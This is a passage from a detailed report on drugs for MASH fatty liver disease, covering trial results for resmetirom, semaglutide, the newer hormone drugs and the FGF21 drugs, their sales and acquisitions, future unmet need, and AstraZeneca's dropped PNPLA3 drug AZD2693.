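Thyroid hormone has two main types of receptor, alpha and beta. The liver has mostly beta, while the heart and bone have mostly alpha. Too much hormone acting on alpha speeds up the heart, can disturb its rhythm and makes bone break down faster. Thyroid hormone itself would therefore be a poor treatment for MASH, since a dose large enough to clear fat from the liver could harm the heart and bones.

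Resmetirom largely avoids this problem because it activates beta much more readily than alpha. The chemists who developed it reported in 2014 that it was about 28 times as selective for beta in a laboratory test. It also collects in the liver, where transport proteins carry it into its cells, so less of it reaches other organs.

*Resmetirom for nonalcoholic fatty liver disease* (Harrison, Taub and colleagues, 2023) reports that people with MASH have less thyroid hormone activity in the liver than healthy people. Resmetirom makes up for part of that loss. The low activity may be more a result of the disease than a cause, but raising it can still help if doing so makes the liver burn surplus fat.

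Doctors have known for decades that thyroid hormone lowers cholesterol. In the early 1970s, researchers in a large American trial stopped giving heart patients dextrothyroxine, a mirror image of thyroxine, because too many of them were dying. In 2012 the Swedish company Karo Bio abandoned a more selective drug, eprotirome, after it damaged cartilage in dogs. Resmetirom came out of research at Roche, and Madrigal still pays Roche royalties.

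Resmetirom's history doesn't fit well with AstraZeneca's explanation for the lack of MASH treatments. The first drug approved for MASH acts on a receptor that scientists had understood for years, and the hard part was making a molecule selective enough to be safe.

### From phase 2 to MAESTRO-NASH

Madrigal had better evidence before phase 3 than most of its rivals. In its phase 2 trial, 84 patients took resmetirom and 41 took a placebo for 36 weeks, according to the review *Resmetirom in the Management of Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease and Steatohepatitis*. The main measure was the change in liver fat on an MRI scan at week 12. Liver fat fell by 32.9% on the drug and 10.4% on placebo. These are relative changes, so a liver that was 20% fat would drop to about 13% on the drug.

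The trial was too small to show whether resmetirom improved scarring, but it suggested that losing liver fat went along with healthier tissue. Harrison and colleagues note that MASH resolved in 37% of the patients whose liver fat fell by at least 30% on resmetirom. In an extension of the trial, patients on 80 mg or 100 mg lost at least half of their liver fat, and Madrigal took those two doses into phase 3.

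The main phase 3 trial, MAESTRO-NASH, enrolled adults with biopsy-confirmed MASH, an activity score of at least 4 and scarring from stage F1 to F3. Researchers randomly assigned them to 80 mg of resmetirom, 100 mg of resmetirom or a placebo once a day, and took a second biopsy after 52 weeks. The results below are from the review *Resmetirom for MASH* and cover the 966 patients in the main analysis.

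| Result | 80 mg | 100 mg | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 322 | 323 | 321 |
| Fibrosis improvement | 24.2% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| MASH resolution | 25.9% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Change in liver fat | −35.4% | −46.6% | −8.7% |
| Change in LDL cholesterol | −13.6% | −16.3% | +0.1% |
| Diarrhoea | 27% | 33.4% | 15.6% |

Both doses beat placebo on both biopsy endpoints, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for any of the four differences.

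### What the fibrosis result means for patients

Liver scarring improved in 25.9% of patients on 100 mg of resmetirom and 14.2% of those on placebo, a difference of 11.7 percentage points. At that rate, doctors would need to treat about nine people for a year for one extra person to improve (1 ÷ 0.117 ≈ 8.5).

Out of 1,000 patients on the 100 mg dose, about 259 would have an improvement in liver scarring and 741 would not. About 142 of those 259 would have improved on placebo too, so 117 would improve because of the drug. On 80 mg, one extra patient improves for every ten treated. The drug has a larger effect on MASH resolution, with one extra success for about every five patients treated at 100 mg.

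These figures are imprecise because each group had only about 320 patients. A rough calculation suggests that the true share of patients whose scarring improved was between 6 and 18 percentage points higher on 100 mg than on placebo. Doctors might therefore need to treat as few as six patients, or as many as about 18, for one more to improve.

Obeticholic acid's advantage over placebo in reducing scarring was about the same as resmetirom's, at 12.8 percentage points, so the size of that effect had little to do with why the FDA approved resmetirom and rejected obeticholic acid. Resmetirom did better on MASH resolution, and it lowers LDL cholesterol, which obeticholic acid raised.

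Resmetirom's most common side effect is diarrhoea. At the higher dose, the drug caused diarrhoea in about three patients for every two whose scarring it improved, but the diarrhoea typically lasted two to three weeks.

Madrigal also ran a safety trial, MAESTRO-NAFLD-1, in 1,143 people diagnosed without a biopsy. Harrison and colleagues reported serious adverse events in 4% to 7% of patients in the resmetirom groups and 6% of those on placebo. Diarrhoea and nausea were more common on the drug, mainly in the first 12 weeks. These results are reassuring about sudden harm, but the trial lasted a year, which is too short to rule out slow effects on bone.

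### Approval in the United States and Europe

The FDA approved resmetirom on 14 March 2024 for adults with F2 or F3 scarring, alongside diet and exercise. POZ, an American health magazine, reported at the time that patients do not need a biopsy to get it. Doctors can choose patients with blood tests and scans instead, which makes the drug much easier to prescribe than it was to test.

The FDA granted resmetirom accelerated approval, so Madrigal still has to confirm that the drug benefits patients. The agency relied on biopsies from month 12 of MAESTRO-NASH, a trial planned to last 54 months (Goodfellow, 2024, *FDA approves first treatment for liver scarring due to fatty liver disease*). The rest of the trial follows patients to see whether the drug prevents cirrhosis, liver failure and death.

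The European Commission conditionally approved the drug in August 2025 for the same stages of scarring. Madrigal was well placed for this because its trial had met both biopsy endpoints, as the European regulator asks. The company launched the drug first in Germany. Britain approved it in June 2026, according to *AKTIONÄR-Tipp Madrigal* (Schlegel, 2026), a report in a German investor magazine.

### Sales and price

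Sales have grown quickly. Most of the figures below come from Madrigal's reports for full-year 2025 and the first two quarters of 2026. The third-quarter figures come from Edgeman (2026), *Madrigal Pharmaceuticals (NASDAQ:MDGL) Releases Quarterly Earnings Results*.

| Period | Net sales | Patients on the drug at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $958.4 million | more than 36,250 |
| January to March 2026 | $311.3 million | more than 42,250 |
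| April to June 2026 | $364.3 million | more than 49,000 |
| July to September 2026 | $431.3 million | more than 55,850 |

Madrigal made its first quarterly profit, $55.4 million, in the third quarter. It kept adding 6,000 to 7,000 patients a quarter in 2026, even though semaglutide had become a competitor.

Resmetirom could reach many more patients. Edgeman reports that Madrigal's managers estimate US diagnosis and treatment rates at around 10% each. If a tenth of patients are diagnosed and a tenth of those take the drug, about 1% of all patients are on treatment. That roughly fits the FDA's estimate of 6 to 8 million eligible Americans.

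At launch, Madrigal set a US list price of $47,400 a year. Drug companies usually collect less than the list price because they give insurers discounts. Third-quarter sales averaged about $8,200 per patient, or roughly $33,000 a year. If nearly nine people must take the drug for one extra person's scarring to improve, insurers and patients pay about $280,000 for each such improvement in the first year. That money also buys other benefits, including lower cholesterol. Still, the amount helps explain why the cost of MASH treatment was a main topic at the Liver Meeting in Denver in November 2026 (McNulty, 2026, *The Liver Meeting 2026 Highlights Hepatitis Delta, PBC Targets, MASH Costs*).

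These sales give AstraZeneca a better commercial argument for MASH than any available in 2019, when selonsertib failed. They show that a drug with a modest effect on scarring can earn more than $1 billion a year. AstraZeneca did not mention resmetirom's sales in its short public explanation of the insitro deal, so it is only a reasonable guess that they influenced its choice.

### Does it prevent liver failure and death?

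No trial has yet shown that resmetirom helps people avoid liver failure or live longer. The review *Evidence-Based Management of MASLD* (2026) does not grade the quality of the evidence, because the evidence rests on one main trial with a short follow-up and biopsy endpoints. Madrigal Pharmaceuticals gave no results from the longer part of MAESTRO-NASH in its July 2026 update.

Data from ordinary medical practice are encouraging but weak. *Real-World Resmetirom Data Show Liver Stiffness Gains in MASH* (Brooks, 2026) reports results that Madrigal announced in November 2026. Among patients who had two measurements, 37% to 55% had a drop in liver stiffness of at least 25% after about a year. These analyses had no placebo group, which is a serious gap because stiffness can also fall in patients who don't take the drug. In MAESTRO-NAFLD-1, among patients who started with stiffer livers, stiffness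 fell by 1.70 units on 100 mg, 1.02 on 80 mg and 1.19 on placebo, and neither dose clearly beat placebo. Those patients had fairly mild disease and many missed doses during the pandemic, so the trial may have understated the drug's effect.

Another study used medical records to compare patients on resmetirom with similar patients on semaglutide. *Resmetirom Tied to Lower MACE vs Semaglutide in Real-World MASLD Analysis* (Brooks, 2026) reported that those on resmetirom had fewer deaths and major heart events over two years. The researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics, but doctors may prescribe the two drugs to different kinds of people for reasons not in the records. It would take a randomised trial to tell whether the drugs themselves made the difference.

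### Patients with cirrhosis

Patients with cirrhosis have the most urgent need, but no drug was approved for MASH at that stage as of October (Brooks, 2026, *Efruxifermin Shows Durable Antifibrotic Response in MASH Through 96 Weeks*). Madrigal Pharmaceuticals says these patients' risk of dying from liver disease is 42 times that of patients without scarring.

Madrigal has some early results in compensated cirrhosis, the stage before the liver starts to fail. At the start of an extension of MAESTRO-NAFLD-1, a risk model classed 75% of these patients as likely to have dangerously high pressure in the vein that feeds the liver. Two years later, the share had fallen to 54.5%. Everyone in the extension took resmetirom, so there was no placebo group for comparison, and the model estimates the risk without measuring the pressure. In a later analysis of the same trial, patients with cirrhosis also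 reported modestly less worry and distress about their health (Younossi, 2026, *Quality of Life With Resmetirom in MASH Cirrhosis*).

MAESTRO-NASH-OUTCOMES, a much stronger test now under way, compares resmetirom with placebo in 845 patients with compensated cirrhosis and counts events such as liver failure, transplants and deaths. These patients get worse faster than people with F2 or F3 scarring, so the trial can produce results sooner. Edgeman reports that Madrigal expects results in late 2027 and says events and dropouts are in line with its forecasts. The company also said a good result could support full approval for the patients resmetirom is already approved to treat.

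Madrigal plans to start another phase 3 trial, MAESTRO-CSPH, in the first half of 2027. It will be larger than the current trial and include more patients with high pressure in the portal vein, who are more likely to have complications. Results are not due until the early 2030s. Madrigal may be starting it before the current trial has results partly in case those results are unclear.

### The patients whose scars do not improve

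Some of the 74% of patients whose scarring did not improve on 100 mg may need more time, because a liver that took decades to scar may not heal within a year. Others may have improved without the biopsy showing it. A new target would be most useful for the rest.

Nobody can yet predict which patients will respond to resmetirom. Madrigal says the drug works across all patient subgroups. If so, the characteristics doctors usually record don't separate responders from non-responders. This is consistent with AstraZeneca's view that MASH patients differ in their underlying biology, but it is not evidence for it.

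Madrigal's own approach is to combine resmetirom with other drugs. Its analysis of MAESTRO-NASH suggested that resmetirom worked better on scarring in patients who lost at least 5% of their weight, though those patients may also have differed in other ways that helped their livers. The company plans three phase 2 combination trials in 2027. One adds a hormone-based pill that reduces appetite, and another adds a drug that blocks DGAT2, an enzyme liver cells use to make fat. The third adds an siRNA against PNPLA3, the gene AstraZeneca had targeted with AZD2693.

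## Semaglutide and the newer hormone drugs for MASH

In August 2025, semaglutide became the second drug approved for MASH. It is a weekly injection that the Danish company Novo Nordisk sells for weight loss as Wegovy. Resmetirom acts inside liver cells, whereas semaglutide works mostly elsewhere in the body. It reduces appetite, so patients lose weight and less fat reaches the liver. Rivals are testing stronger drugs of the same type. Three large companies have also bought drugs that mimic a different hormone, FGF21, and may act on scarring more directly.

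If insitro finds a good MASH target in 2027, a drug against it could not reach patients before the mid-2030s. By then, hormone drugs will have been on the market for MASH for about ten years.

### How a gut hormone helps the liver

After a meal, the gut releases glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1), a hormone that prompts the pancreas to release insulin, slows stomach emptying and makes people feel full. The body breaks down natural GLP-1 within minutes. Semaglutide activates the GLP-1 receptor too, but lasts long enough to be injected once a week.

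Liver cells lack the GLP-1 receptor, according to Sanyal, Bedossa and colleagues (2024) in *A Phase 2 Randomized Trial of Survodutide in MASH and Fibrosis*, so semaglutide has to help them indirectly. Petta, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe several ways it helps in *Focus on Semaglutide 2.4 mg/week for the Treatment of Metabolic Dysfunction‐Associated Steatohepatitis*. Patients eat less, and about 15% of the fat in a fatty liver comes straight from food. Their tissues respond better to insulin, so fat tissue releases fewer fatty acids into the blood. The liver also makes less new fat because less sugar reaches it.

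Semaglutide may also act on the liver directly. In obese mice, it reduced the activity of fat-making pathways in the liver, which weight loss may not fully explain, and immune cells or blood vessels in the liver might carry its receptor. Petta and colleagues consider a direct effect in people unsettled. They also note that semaglutide does not appear to speed up the removal of collagen already in the liver, so old scars have to heal through the liver's own repair once the injury stops. *Management of obesity in advanced chronic liver disease* argues that this is why scarring improves later than steatohepatitis when a drug acts outside the liver.

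### The ESSENCE trial

Novo Nordisk's phase 2 trial showed this delay. In the trial, 320 adults took daily injections for 72 weeks, according to the review *Emerging role of GLP-1 mono, dual, and triple agonists*. MASH resolved in 59% of patients on the highest dose and 17% of those on placebo. Scarring improved in 43% of the highest-dose group and 33% of the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

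The phase 3 trial, ESSENCE, enrolled 1,197 patients with F2 or F3 scarring, HealthDay (2025) reported. Patients take 2.4 mg of semaglutide or a placebo once a week for 240 weeks. The first part of the trial compared biopsies at week 72 in the first 800 patients, of whom 534 took the drug. More than two-thirds of the 800 had F3 scarring, and their average body mass index was 34.6, well into the obese range, according to *Semaglutide 2.4 mg in Participants With Metabolic Dysfunction‐Associated Steatohepatitis*. Petta and colleagues give these results:

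| Result at 72 weeks | Semaglutide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| MASH resolution | 62.9% | 34.3% |
| Fibrosis improvement | 36.8% | 22.4% |
| Both in the same patient | 32.7% | 16.1% |
| Liver stiffness down by at least 30% | 52.0% | 30.3% |
| Change in body weight | −10.5% | −2.0% |

The difference for fibrosis was 14.4 percentage points (confidence interval 7.5 to 21.3). Doctors would need to treat about seven people for 72 weeks to improve scarring in one extra person. The figure for resmetirom was about nine after a year, but ESSENCE ran 20 weeks longer with different patients and pathologists, so the two trials can't show which drug is better.

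About half of the patients whose MASH resolved on semaglutide had no improvement in scarring, but MASH also resolved in nearly nine in ten of those whose scarring improved. This fits the idea that the inflammation has to clear before the scars can heal, and suggests that more patients might improve with longer treatment.

The size of ESSENCE is a more likely explanation for its better fibrosis result than the higher dose and longer treatment to which Petta and colleagues partly attribute it. The gap between semaglutide and placebo was 10 percentage points in phase 2 and 14 in ESSENCE, which had enough patients to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. The phase 2 dose of 0.4 mg a day adds up to 2.8 mg a week, slightly more than the ESSENCE dose, and *Emerging role* puts the second phase 2 biopsy at week 72, the same week as in ESSENCE.

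Patients tolerated semaglutide fairly well. In *Semaglutide for the Treatment of Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatohepatitis*, Kwo (2025) reports that 2.6% of patients on semaglutide and 3.3% on placebo stopped treatment because of side effects, though nausea and diarrhoea were more common with semaglutide.

On 15 August 2025 the FDA gave semaglutide accelerated approval for MASH, for the same stages of scarring as resmetirom. The FDA says the rest of the ESSENCE trial will test whether the improvements seen on biopsy lead to fewer deaths, liver transplants and other liver-related events. Researchers expect those results in 2029, according to the review *The Role of Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists*.

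### The failed trial in cirrhosis

Semaglutide has not worked in patients whose scarring has reached cirrhosis. *Evolving role of semaglutide in NAFLD* describes a phase 2 trial that gave 47 patients with MASH cirrhosis the same 2.4 mg weekly dose and 24 patients a placebo. After 48 weeks, scarring had improved in 11% of patients on semaglutide (about five people) and 29% of those on placebo (about seven). Semaglutide also did no better than placebo at resolving MASH.

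With so few patients, the apparent advantage for placebo was probably chance, and the trial was too small and too short to rule out a modest benefit from semaglutide. Patients on semaglutide lost weight, and their liver fat and liver enzymes fell more than on placebo, but these metabolic improvements were not enough to shrink the scars within a year.

A biopsy may miss part of the benefit of GLP-1 drugs in cirrhosis. Kwo cites studies of medical databases in which patients on these drugs had fewer complications, such as fluid in the abdomen, but these were not randomised trials.

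### Tirzepatide, survodutide and retatrutide

The next drugs imitate one or two other hormones as well as GLP-1. Tirzepatide, from the American company Eli Lilly, also imitates GIP, another gut hormone, which helps fat tissue store fat that might otherwise end up in the liver. Survodutide, from the German company Boehringer Ingelheim, imitates GLP-1 and glucagon. Liver cells have glucagon receptors, and activating them makes the liver burn more fat, so survodutide should act on the liver directly as well as through weight loss. Lilly's retatrutide imitates all three hormones.

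Tirzepatide has the best biopsy results of the three. Its phase 2 trial, SYNERGY-NASH, treated 190 people with obesity and F2 or F3 scarring for 52 weeks. MASH resolved in 44%, 56% and 62% of patients on the three doses and in 10% on placebo, according to the review *Pharmacological treatment of MASH*. Scarring improved in 51% to 55% of patients on the drug and 30% on placebo, but the researchers did not formally test that difference. Unlike MASH resolution, improvement in scarring did not become more common at higher doses.

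Survodutide's phase 2 trial treated 293 people with F1 to F3 scarring for 48 weeks. It measured improvement in MASH, a looser standard than resolution. Sanyal and colleagues report that MASH improved in 47% of patients on the lowest dose, 62% on the middle dose and 43% on the highest, compared with 14% on placebo. Scarring improved in 34% to 36% of patients on the drug and 22% on placebo.

The highest dose may have done worse than the middle one because of side effects. Across all doses, 20% of patients on survodutide stopped because of side effects, compared with 3% on placebo, and the main analysis counted anyone without a second biopsy as a failure. Among patients who had two biopsies, grouped by the dose they actually took, MASH improved in up to 83% on the drug and 18% on placebo. The 83% figure shows what the drug can do in people who tolerate it, so the lower figures from the main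 analysis are a better guide to what happens when a doctor prescribes it.

Side effects remained a problem in survodutide's larger obesity trial, SYNCHRONIZE-1. BioPharm International (2026) reports that 19.0% of patients stopped the drug because of stomach and bowel problems, compared with 2.9% on placebo. *Boehringer Ingelheim eyes MASH as the next front for survodutide* (Buntz, 2026) reports that patients on the higher dose lost 13.0% of their weight, compared with 5.4% on placebo. *Survodutide Meets CV Safety End Point in SYNCHRONIZE-CVOT* (Steinzor, 2026) reported in November that a separate trial found no increase in heart attacks, strokes and similar events. This is reassuring for MASH patients, who have a high risk of heart disease.

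Retatrutide causes the most weight loss. *Retatrutide Tops Semaglutide on A1C, Weight in Head-to-Head Trial* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that in a phase 3 trial, patients with type 2 diabetes lost more than twice as much weight on retatrutide as on semaglutide over 80 weeks. In an earlier obesity trial, MRI scans of 98 participants with fatty livers showed that liver fat fell by about 82% over 24 weeks on the highest dose and did not change on placebo. Lilly has not reported biopsy results in MASH, so nobody knows how much retatrutide improves scarring.

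Trials of efinopegdutide, a similar drug from the American company Merck, give some reason to doubt that removing more liver fat will bring a matching gain in resolving MASH. Like survodutide, efinopegdutide imitates GLP-1 and glucagon. *Management of MASLD/MASH* lists a 24-week trial in which it cut liver fat by 73%, compared with 42% for semaglutide. Its advantage in resolving MASH was smaller. McNulty reports that in a later trial of 381 patients with F2 or F3 scarring, MASH resolved in 56% to 63% of those on efinopegdutide, 53% on semaglutide and 13% on placebo. *Efinopegdutide Improves MASH Resolution, Fibrosis in Phase 2b Trial* (Schattenberg, 2026) reports that scarring improved in about half of patients on the 7 mg dose.

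As of late 2026, semaglutide is the only drug in this group with FDA approval for MASH. The others are in large phase 3 trials or have yet to start them. Boehringer plans to enrol 1,800 people in its LIVERAGE trial and follow them for up to seven years. Lilly plans to enrol about 4,500 in SYNERGY-Outcomes and follow them for more than four years. The Lilly trial will test whether tirzepatide and retatrutide prevent serious liver problems, according to the review *From pathophysiology to therapy*. Full results from either trial are unlikely before the early 2030s.

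### The FGF21 drugs

The liver makes most of the body's fibroblast growth factor 21 (FGF21), a hormone that helps control how tissues burn fat and respond to insulin. The natural hormone breaks down quickly, so companies have engineered longer-lasting versions. Because these drugs cause little weight loss, any reduction in scarring must come from another effect. They could therefore be combined with semaglutide as well as compete with it.

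Efruxifermin has the longest biopsy record. Its two phase 2 trials compared two weekly doses with placebo for 96 weeks, HARMONY in 126 patients with F2 or F3 scarring and SYMMETRY in 181 with compensated cirrhosis. Brooks reports the share of patients whose scarring improved, among those who had a biopsy at each point:

| Trial | When | Efruxifermin 50 mg | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARMONY (F2 or F3) | Week 24 | 41% | 20% |
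| HARMONY (F2 or F3) | Week 96 | 75% | 24% |
| SYMMETRY (cirrhosis) | Week 36 | 24% | 14% |
| SYMMETRY (cirrhosis) | Week 96 | 39% | 15% |

The 75% is the highest fibrosis figure for any drug discussed here, but it leaves out patients who had no biopsy at week 96, and only 88 of the 126 HARMONY patients had one. Counting the rest as failures would give roughly 50% on the drug and under 20% on placebo. That would still be a very good result, though from a group of about 40 people.

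The cirrhosis result is weaker. SYMMETRY missed its main goal at week 36, and the benefit appeared only at the week 96 biopsy. Among everyone who entered the trial, scarring had improved by then in 29% of patients on the higher dose and 11% on placebo. Earlier MASH drugs went into phase 3 on similar secondary results and failed. But efruxifermin's benefit grew with time in both trials, and liver stiffness also fell.

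The drug also has side effects. About half of patients on the higher dose had diarrhoea, compared with 30% on placebo. In SYMMETRY, 17% of patients on that dose stopped treatment because of side effects. Bone density fell slightly in both trials, although fractures did not increase. The loss matters because people with cirrhosis may take the drug for years. Efruxifermin's phase 3 trials were still enrolling in October 2026.

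A smaller share of patients improved on pegozafermin, a second FGF21 drug, in a shorter trial. Loomba and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2023 that, after 24 weeks, scarring had improved in 26% of patients on 30 mg a week and 7% on placebo. *Pegozafermin Shows Cirrhosis Regression in Mice* (Abilov, 2026) describes treating mice only once they had advanced scarring or cirrhosis. Collagen in their livers fell below its level before treatment. This is a fairer test than giving a drug before the disease develops, as researchers often do in mice, but selonsertib also looked good in animals before it failed in patients.

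Efimosfermin needs only one injection a month. In a 24-week phase 2 trial, among the 65 patients who had a second biopsy, scarring improved in 45% of those on the drug and 21% of those on placebo. *Once-Monthly Efimosfermin Improves Fibrosis Markers in Phase 2 MASH Study* (Jennings, 2026) reports that liver stiffness and blood markers of fibrosis improved over 52 weeks in patients with F2 to F4 scarring. This evidence is weak because all the patients knew they were taking the drug and there were no biopsy results.

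### What Novo Nordisk, Roche and GSK paid

Three large companies bought the FGF21 drugs within five months in 2025, before any of them had a phase 3 result. In May, GSK agreed to pay Boston Pharmaceuticals $1.2 billion upfront for efimosfermin, and up to $800 million more if the drug meets later milestones. In September, Roche agreed to buy 89bio, which owned pegozafermin, for $2.4 billion, or up to $3.5 billion with later payments. In October, Novo Nordisk agreed to buy Akero, which owned efruxifermin, for $4.7 billion upfront and up to $5.2 billion in total.

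Together the buyers committed about $8.3 billion upfront, roughly 200 times what AstraZeneca is paying insitro. They bought drugs that had already been tested in people, while AstraZeneca is paying for a search that may find nothing. The difference in price shows how much a company can save if it finds a good target early.

The deal terms also suggest that the buyers see unmet need in cirrhosis. Novo Nordisk owes the extra $500 million or so only if the FDA fully approves efruxifermin for compensated cirrhosis. Part of Roche's extra payment depends on a first sale to patients with cirrhosis, and the rest on annual sales of at least $3 billion. Novo Nordisk already owned semaglutide when it paid the highest price of the three, so it evidently did not expect semaglutide to meet the whole need.

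A high price is still only evidence of what the buyer believed when it signed. In 2016 Allergan agreed to pay up to $1.7 billion for Tobira, which owned cenicriviroc, and the drug later failed in phase 3.

### Will patients still need a new drug in the late 2030s?

Approval by the mid-2030s would probably be fast for a drug whose target is found in 2027. On a rough timetable, insitro might need three years to find a development candidate, and animal safety tests would take about another year. Phase 1 and phase 2 trials could last until 2034 or 2035. A phase 3 trial with biopsies and an FDA review would add around four years, putting approval near 2038. If regulators accept a scan or blood test instead of a biopsy, a company might save a year or two.

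Hormone drugs could take most of the market by then, partly because most people with MASH also have obesity, diabetes or a high risk of heart disease, and one injection can treat all of these. Kwo notes that many already take a GLP-1 drug for another reason. If millions of people start these drugs in their forties, fewer of them will develop serious scarring. *Tirzepatide vs SGLT2 Inhibitors in MASLD Across Disease Stages* (Alabbas, 2026), which was not randomised either, used records of people with diabetes and fatty livers. It found that those who started tirzepatide had fewer serious liver problems than those who started SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes pill.

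Falling prices will also help the hormone drugs. Canada has already approved a generic semaglutide, and the main US patent runs out in the early 2030s. In 2038, an insurer could ask every patient to try a cheap generic before it pays for a new MASH drug.

Hormone drugs would also make the new drug harder to test. Suppose the new drug heals scarring in a quarter of the patients who would not otherwise improve. If 20% improve without it, adding it raises the total to 40%. If half already improve on a hormone drug, adding the new drug raises the total only from 50% to 62.5%, and the trial needs about three times as many people to detect the difference.

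But the hormone drugs could win most of the sales and still leave many patients with scarred livers. In ESSENCE, 63% of patients on semaglutide had no improvement in scarring after 72 weeks. In the phase 2 trial of tirzepatide, nearly half of the patients on the drug had no improvement. The efruxifermin results suggest that longer treatment will help some of these patients, though it probably won't help all of them.

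The clearest remaining need is a drug for cirrhosis. None is approved, semaglutide failed in cirrhosis patients, and in SYMMETRY about 70% of patients on the better dose of efruxifermin did not improve. Better drugs for early disease won't end this need soon, because many of the people who will have cirrhosis in 2038 already have scarring and don't know it.

Rodriguez and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 that 65% of American patients without diabetes, and 47% of those with it, stopped their GLP-1 drug within a year. In a Novo Nordisk trial, people who stopped semaglutide regained about two-thirds of their lost weight over the next year. Liver fat probably returns too. Insurers have noticed, and McNulty lists how long patients stay on treatment among the main influences on insurers' MASH costs. Pills, monthly injections and lower prices may keep more people on treatment,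 so the unmet need among those who stop could shrink a good deal by 2038.

Patients without obesity are harder to count. A 2020 review in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* estimated that about 40% of people with fatty liver disease are not obese and about 20% are lean, though far fewer of them may have serious scarring. Kwo points out that ESSENCE included few lean patients, so its results may not apply to them. Weight loss can help people who are overweight but not obese, but it is a poor treatment for thin people. An FGF21 drug might suit thin patients better because it does not depend on weight loss. However, patients in the HARMONY trial had an average body mass index of 38, so it also provides little evidence about thin patients.

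Even widespread use of hormone drugs could leave a large unmet need. If 60% of Americans with F2 or F3 scarring were taking a strong hormone drug and staying on it by 2038, and scarring improved in 60% of those patients, the drugs would have helped 36% of the group. Both assumptions are generous by today's standards. If the group is still about 7 million people, the middle of the FDA's estimate, some 4.5 million would still have scarring that had not improved. Many of them would never develop liver failure, and the group may shrink as obesity treatment spreads.

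So the need for new MASH drugs will probably be smaller and more concentrated in advanced disease, but it is unlikely to disappear. A new drug would have the best chance if it treated cirrhosis or scarring that remains after weight loss. A drug that mainly removed liver fat would compete with cheap semaglutide and several stronger successors, possibly including AstraZeneca's own hormone drugs.

The second part of ESSENCE should be the best test of this forecast. If semaglutide prevents most cases of cirrhosis, new MASH targets will be much harder to justify. Those results should arrive in 2029. A target found in 2027 would still be in laboratory work then, so AstraZeneca could drop the programme before paying for any human trials.

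## AZD2693: AstraZeneca's failed drug against a genetic cause of MASH

Before AstraZeneca hired insitro to look for new MASH targets, it had tested a drug against the best-known genetic cause of the disease. AZD2693, which AstraZeneca developed with the American company Ionis, silences a gene called PNPLA3. A common variant of this gene makes fatty liver, scarring and cirrhosis more likely. In early trials the drug removed most of the gene's messenger RNA from the liver. AstraZeneca then tested it in patients with the variant in a phase 2 trial called FORTUNA, but dropped the drug in November 2025 because it did not work well enough. The company had already dropped AZD7503, a drug against HSD17B13, another gene with good genetic evidence.

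These failures matter for the insitro deal because insitro also uses human genetics to find targets, and few MASH targets have stronger genetic evidence than PNPLA3.

### What PNPLA3 does in liver cells

Liver cells store surplus fat in droplets, mostly as triglycerides. Before a cell can burn or export this fat, enzymes on the droplet's surface must break down the triglycerides. One of the main enzymes is adipose triglyceride lipase (ATGL), which needs a helper protein called CGI-58. PNPLA3, another protein on the droplets, also breaks down triglycerides. According to the review *Current Drug Development Pipeline for MASLD and MASH*, liver cells retain triglycerides and polyunsaturated fatty acids if PNPLA3 activity is too low.

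The harmful variant, I148M, replaces the amino acid isoleucine with methionine at position 148 of the protein. The altered enzyme breaks down less fat. The review *Oligonucleotide therapies for nonalcoholic steatohepatitis* explains that cells normally tag PNPLA3 for destruction, but the altered protein escapes this and builds up on the droplets. Crespo, Alonso-Peña and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Fat* that it ties up CGI-58 there, so ATGL works poorly too.

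This second fault made PNPLA3 attractive to drug developers. If the variant only weakened the enzyme, a drug would have to restore the missing activity, which is usually difficult. A protein that interferes with other enzymes is easier to target, because a drug can stop the cell from making it.

Researchers know less about how the trapped fat leads to scarring. Mice that make too much of the altered protein show signs of chemical stress in their liver cells. PNPLA3 is also active in stellate cells, which form scar tissue in the liver, so the variant may promote scarring through them too.

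### How common the variant is, and how much it raises risk

Researchers linked I148M to fatty liver in 2008 with a genome-wide association study. Crespo and colleagues report that the variant makes up about 49% of copies of the gene in Hispanic populations, 23% in European populations and 17% in African populations. Everyone has two copies. If the copies combine at random, the shares of people with one or two harmful copies are roughly as follows:

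| Population | At least one copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 74% | 24% |
| European | 41% | 5% |
| African | 31% | 3% |

About 30% of MASH patients with F2 or F3 scarring have two copies, according to BioPharm Asia's *Madrigal bolsters MASH pipeline with Arrowhead’s PNPLA3-targeting siRNA* (2026). That is well above the rate in any of these populations, as one would expect if the variant makes advanced disease more likely.

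Crespo and colleagues give an odds ratio of 3.12 for fatty liver disease in people with the variant. If 30% of people without the variant had a fatty liver, about 57% of people with it would, so their risk would be nearly double, not triple. The variant also roughly doubles the rate of cirrhosis and makes liver cancer more likely.

These effects are very large for a common variant. *AZD2693, a PNPLA3 antisense oligonucleotide, for the treatment of MASH* (Armisen, Rauschecker and colleagues, 2025) calls the variant the genetic risk factor with the largest effect on progression to poor liver outcomes in MASH. Most carriers still never develop cirrhosis, and many people with MASH do not carry it.

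### Why silencing the gene looked sound

Animal experiments supported the idea. Mice that lack the gene do not develop fatty livers, so the liver seems able to function without it. The review *Immunological mechanisms and therapeutic targets of fatty liver diseases* describes how an antisense oligonucleotide against PNPLA3 reduced liver fat in mice on a diet that causes MASH. In mice with the human variant, it also reduced inflammation and scarring.

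AstraZeneca could also use genotype to limit its trial to people with a known genetic contribution to their disease. None of the companies whose drugs failed in phase 3 had chosen patients by genotype.

There is some evidence that MASH patients fall into groups with different biology. Crespo and colleagues describe two 2024 studies, one genetic and one based on clinical measurements, that both found two main patterns of fatty liver disease. In one, the problem lies mostly in how liver cells handle fat. In the other, the liver disease comes with obesity, diabetes and more heart disease. The risk of serious liver disease was similar in both. These studies are some of the best support for AstraZeneca's description of MASH as heterogeneous, although many patients fall between the two patterns, and PNPLA3 contributed to both in the genetic study.

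However, the evidence that lowering the PNPLA3 protein later in life would help came only from laboratory work and mice.

### The phase 1 trials

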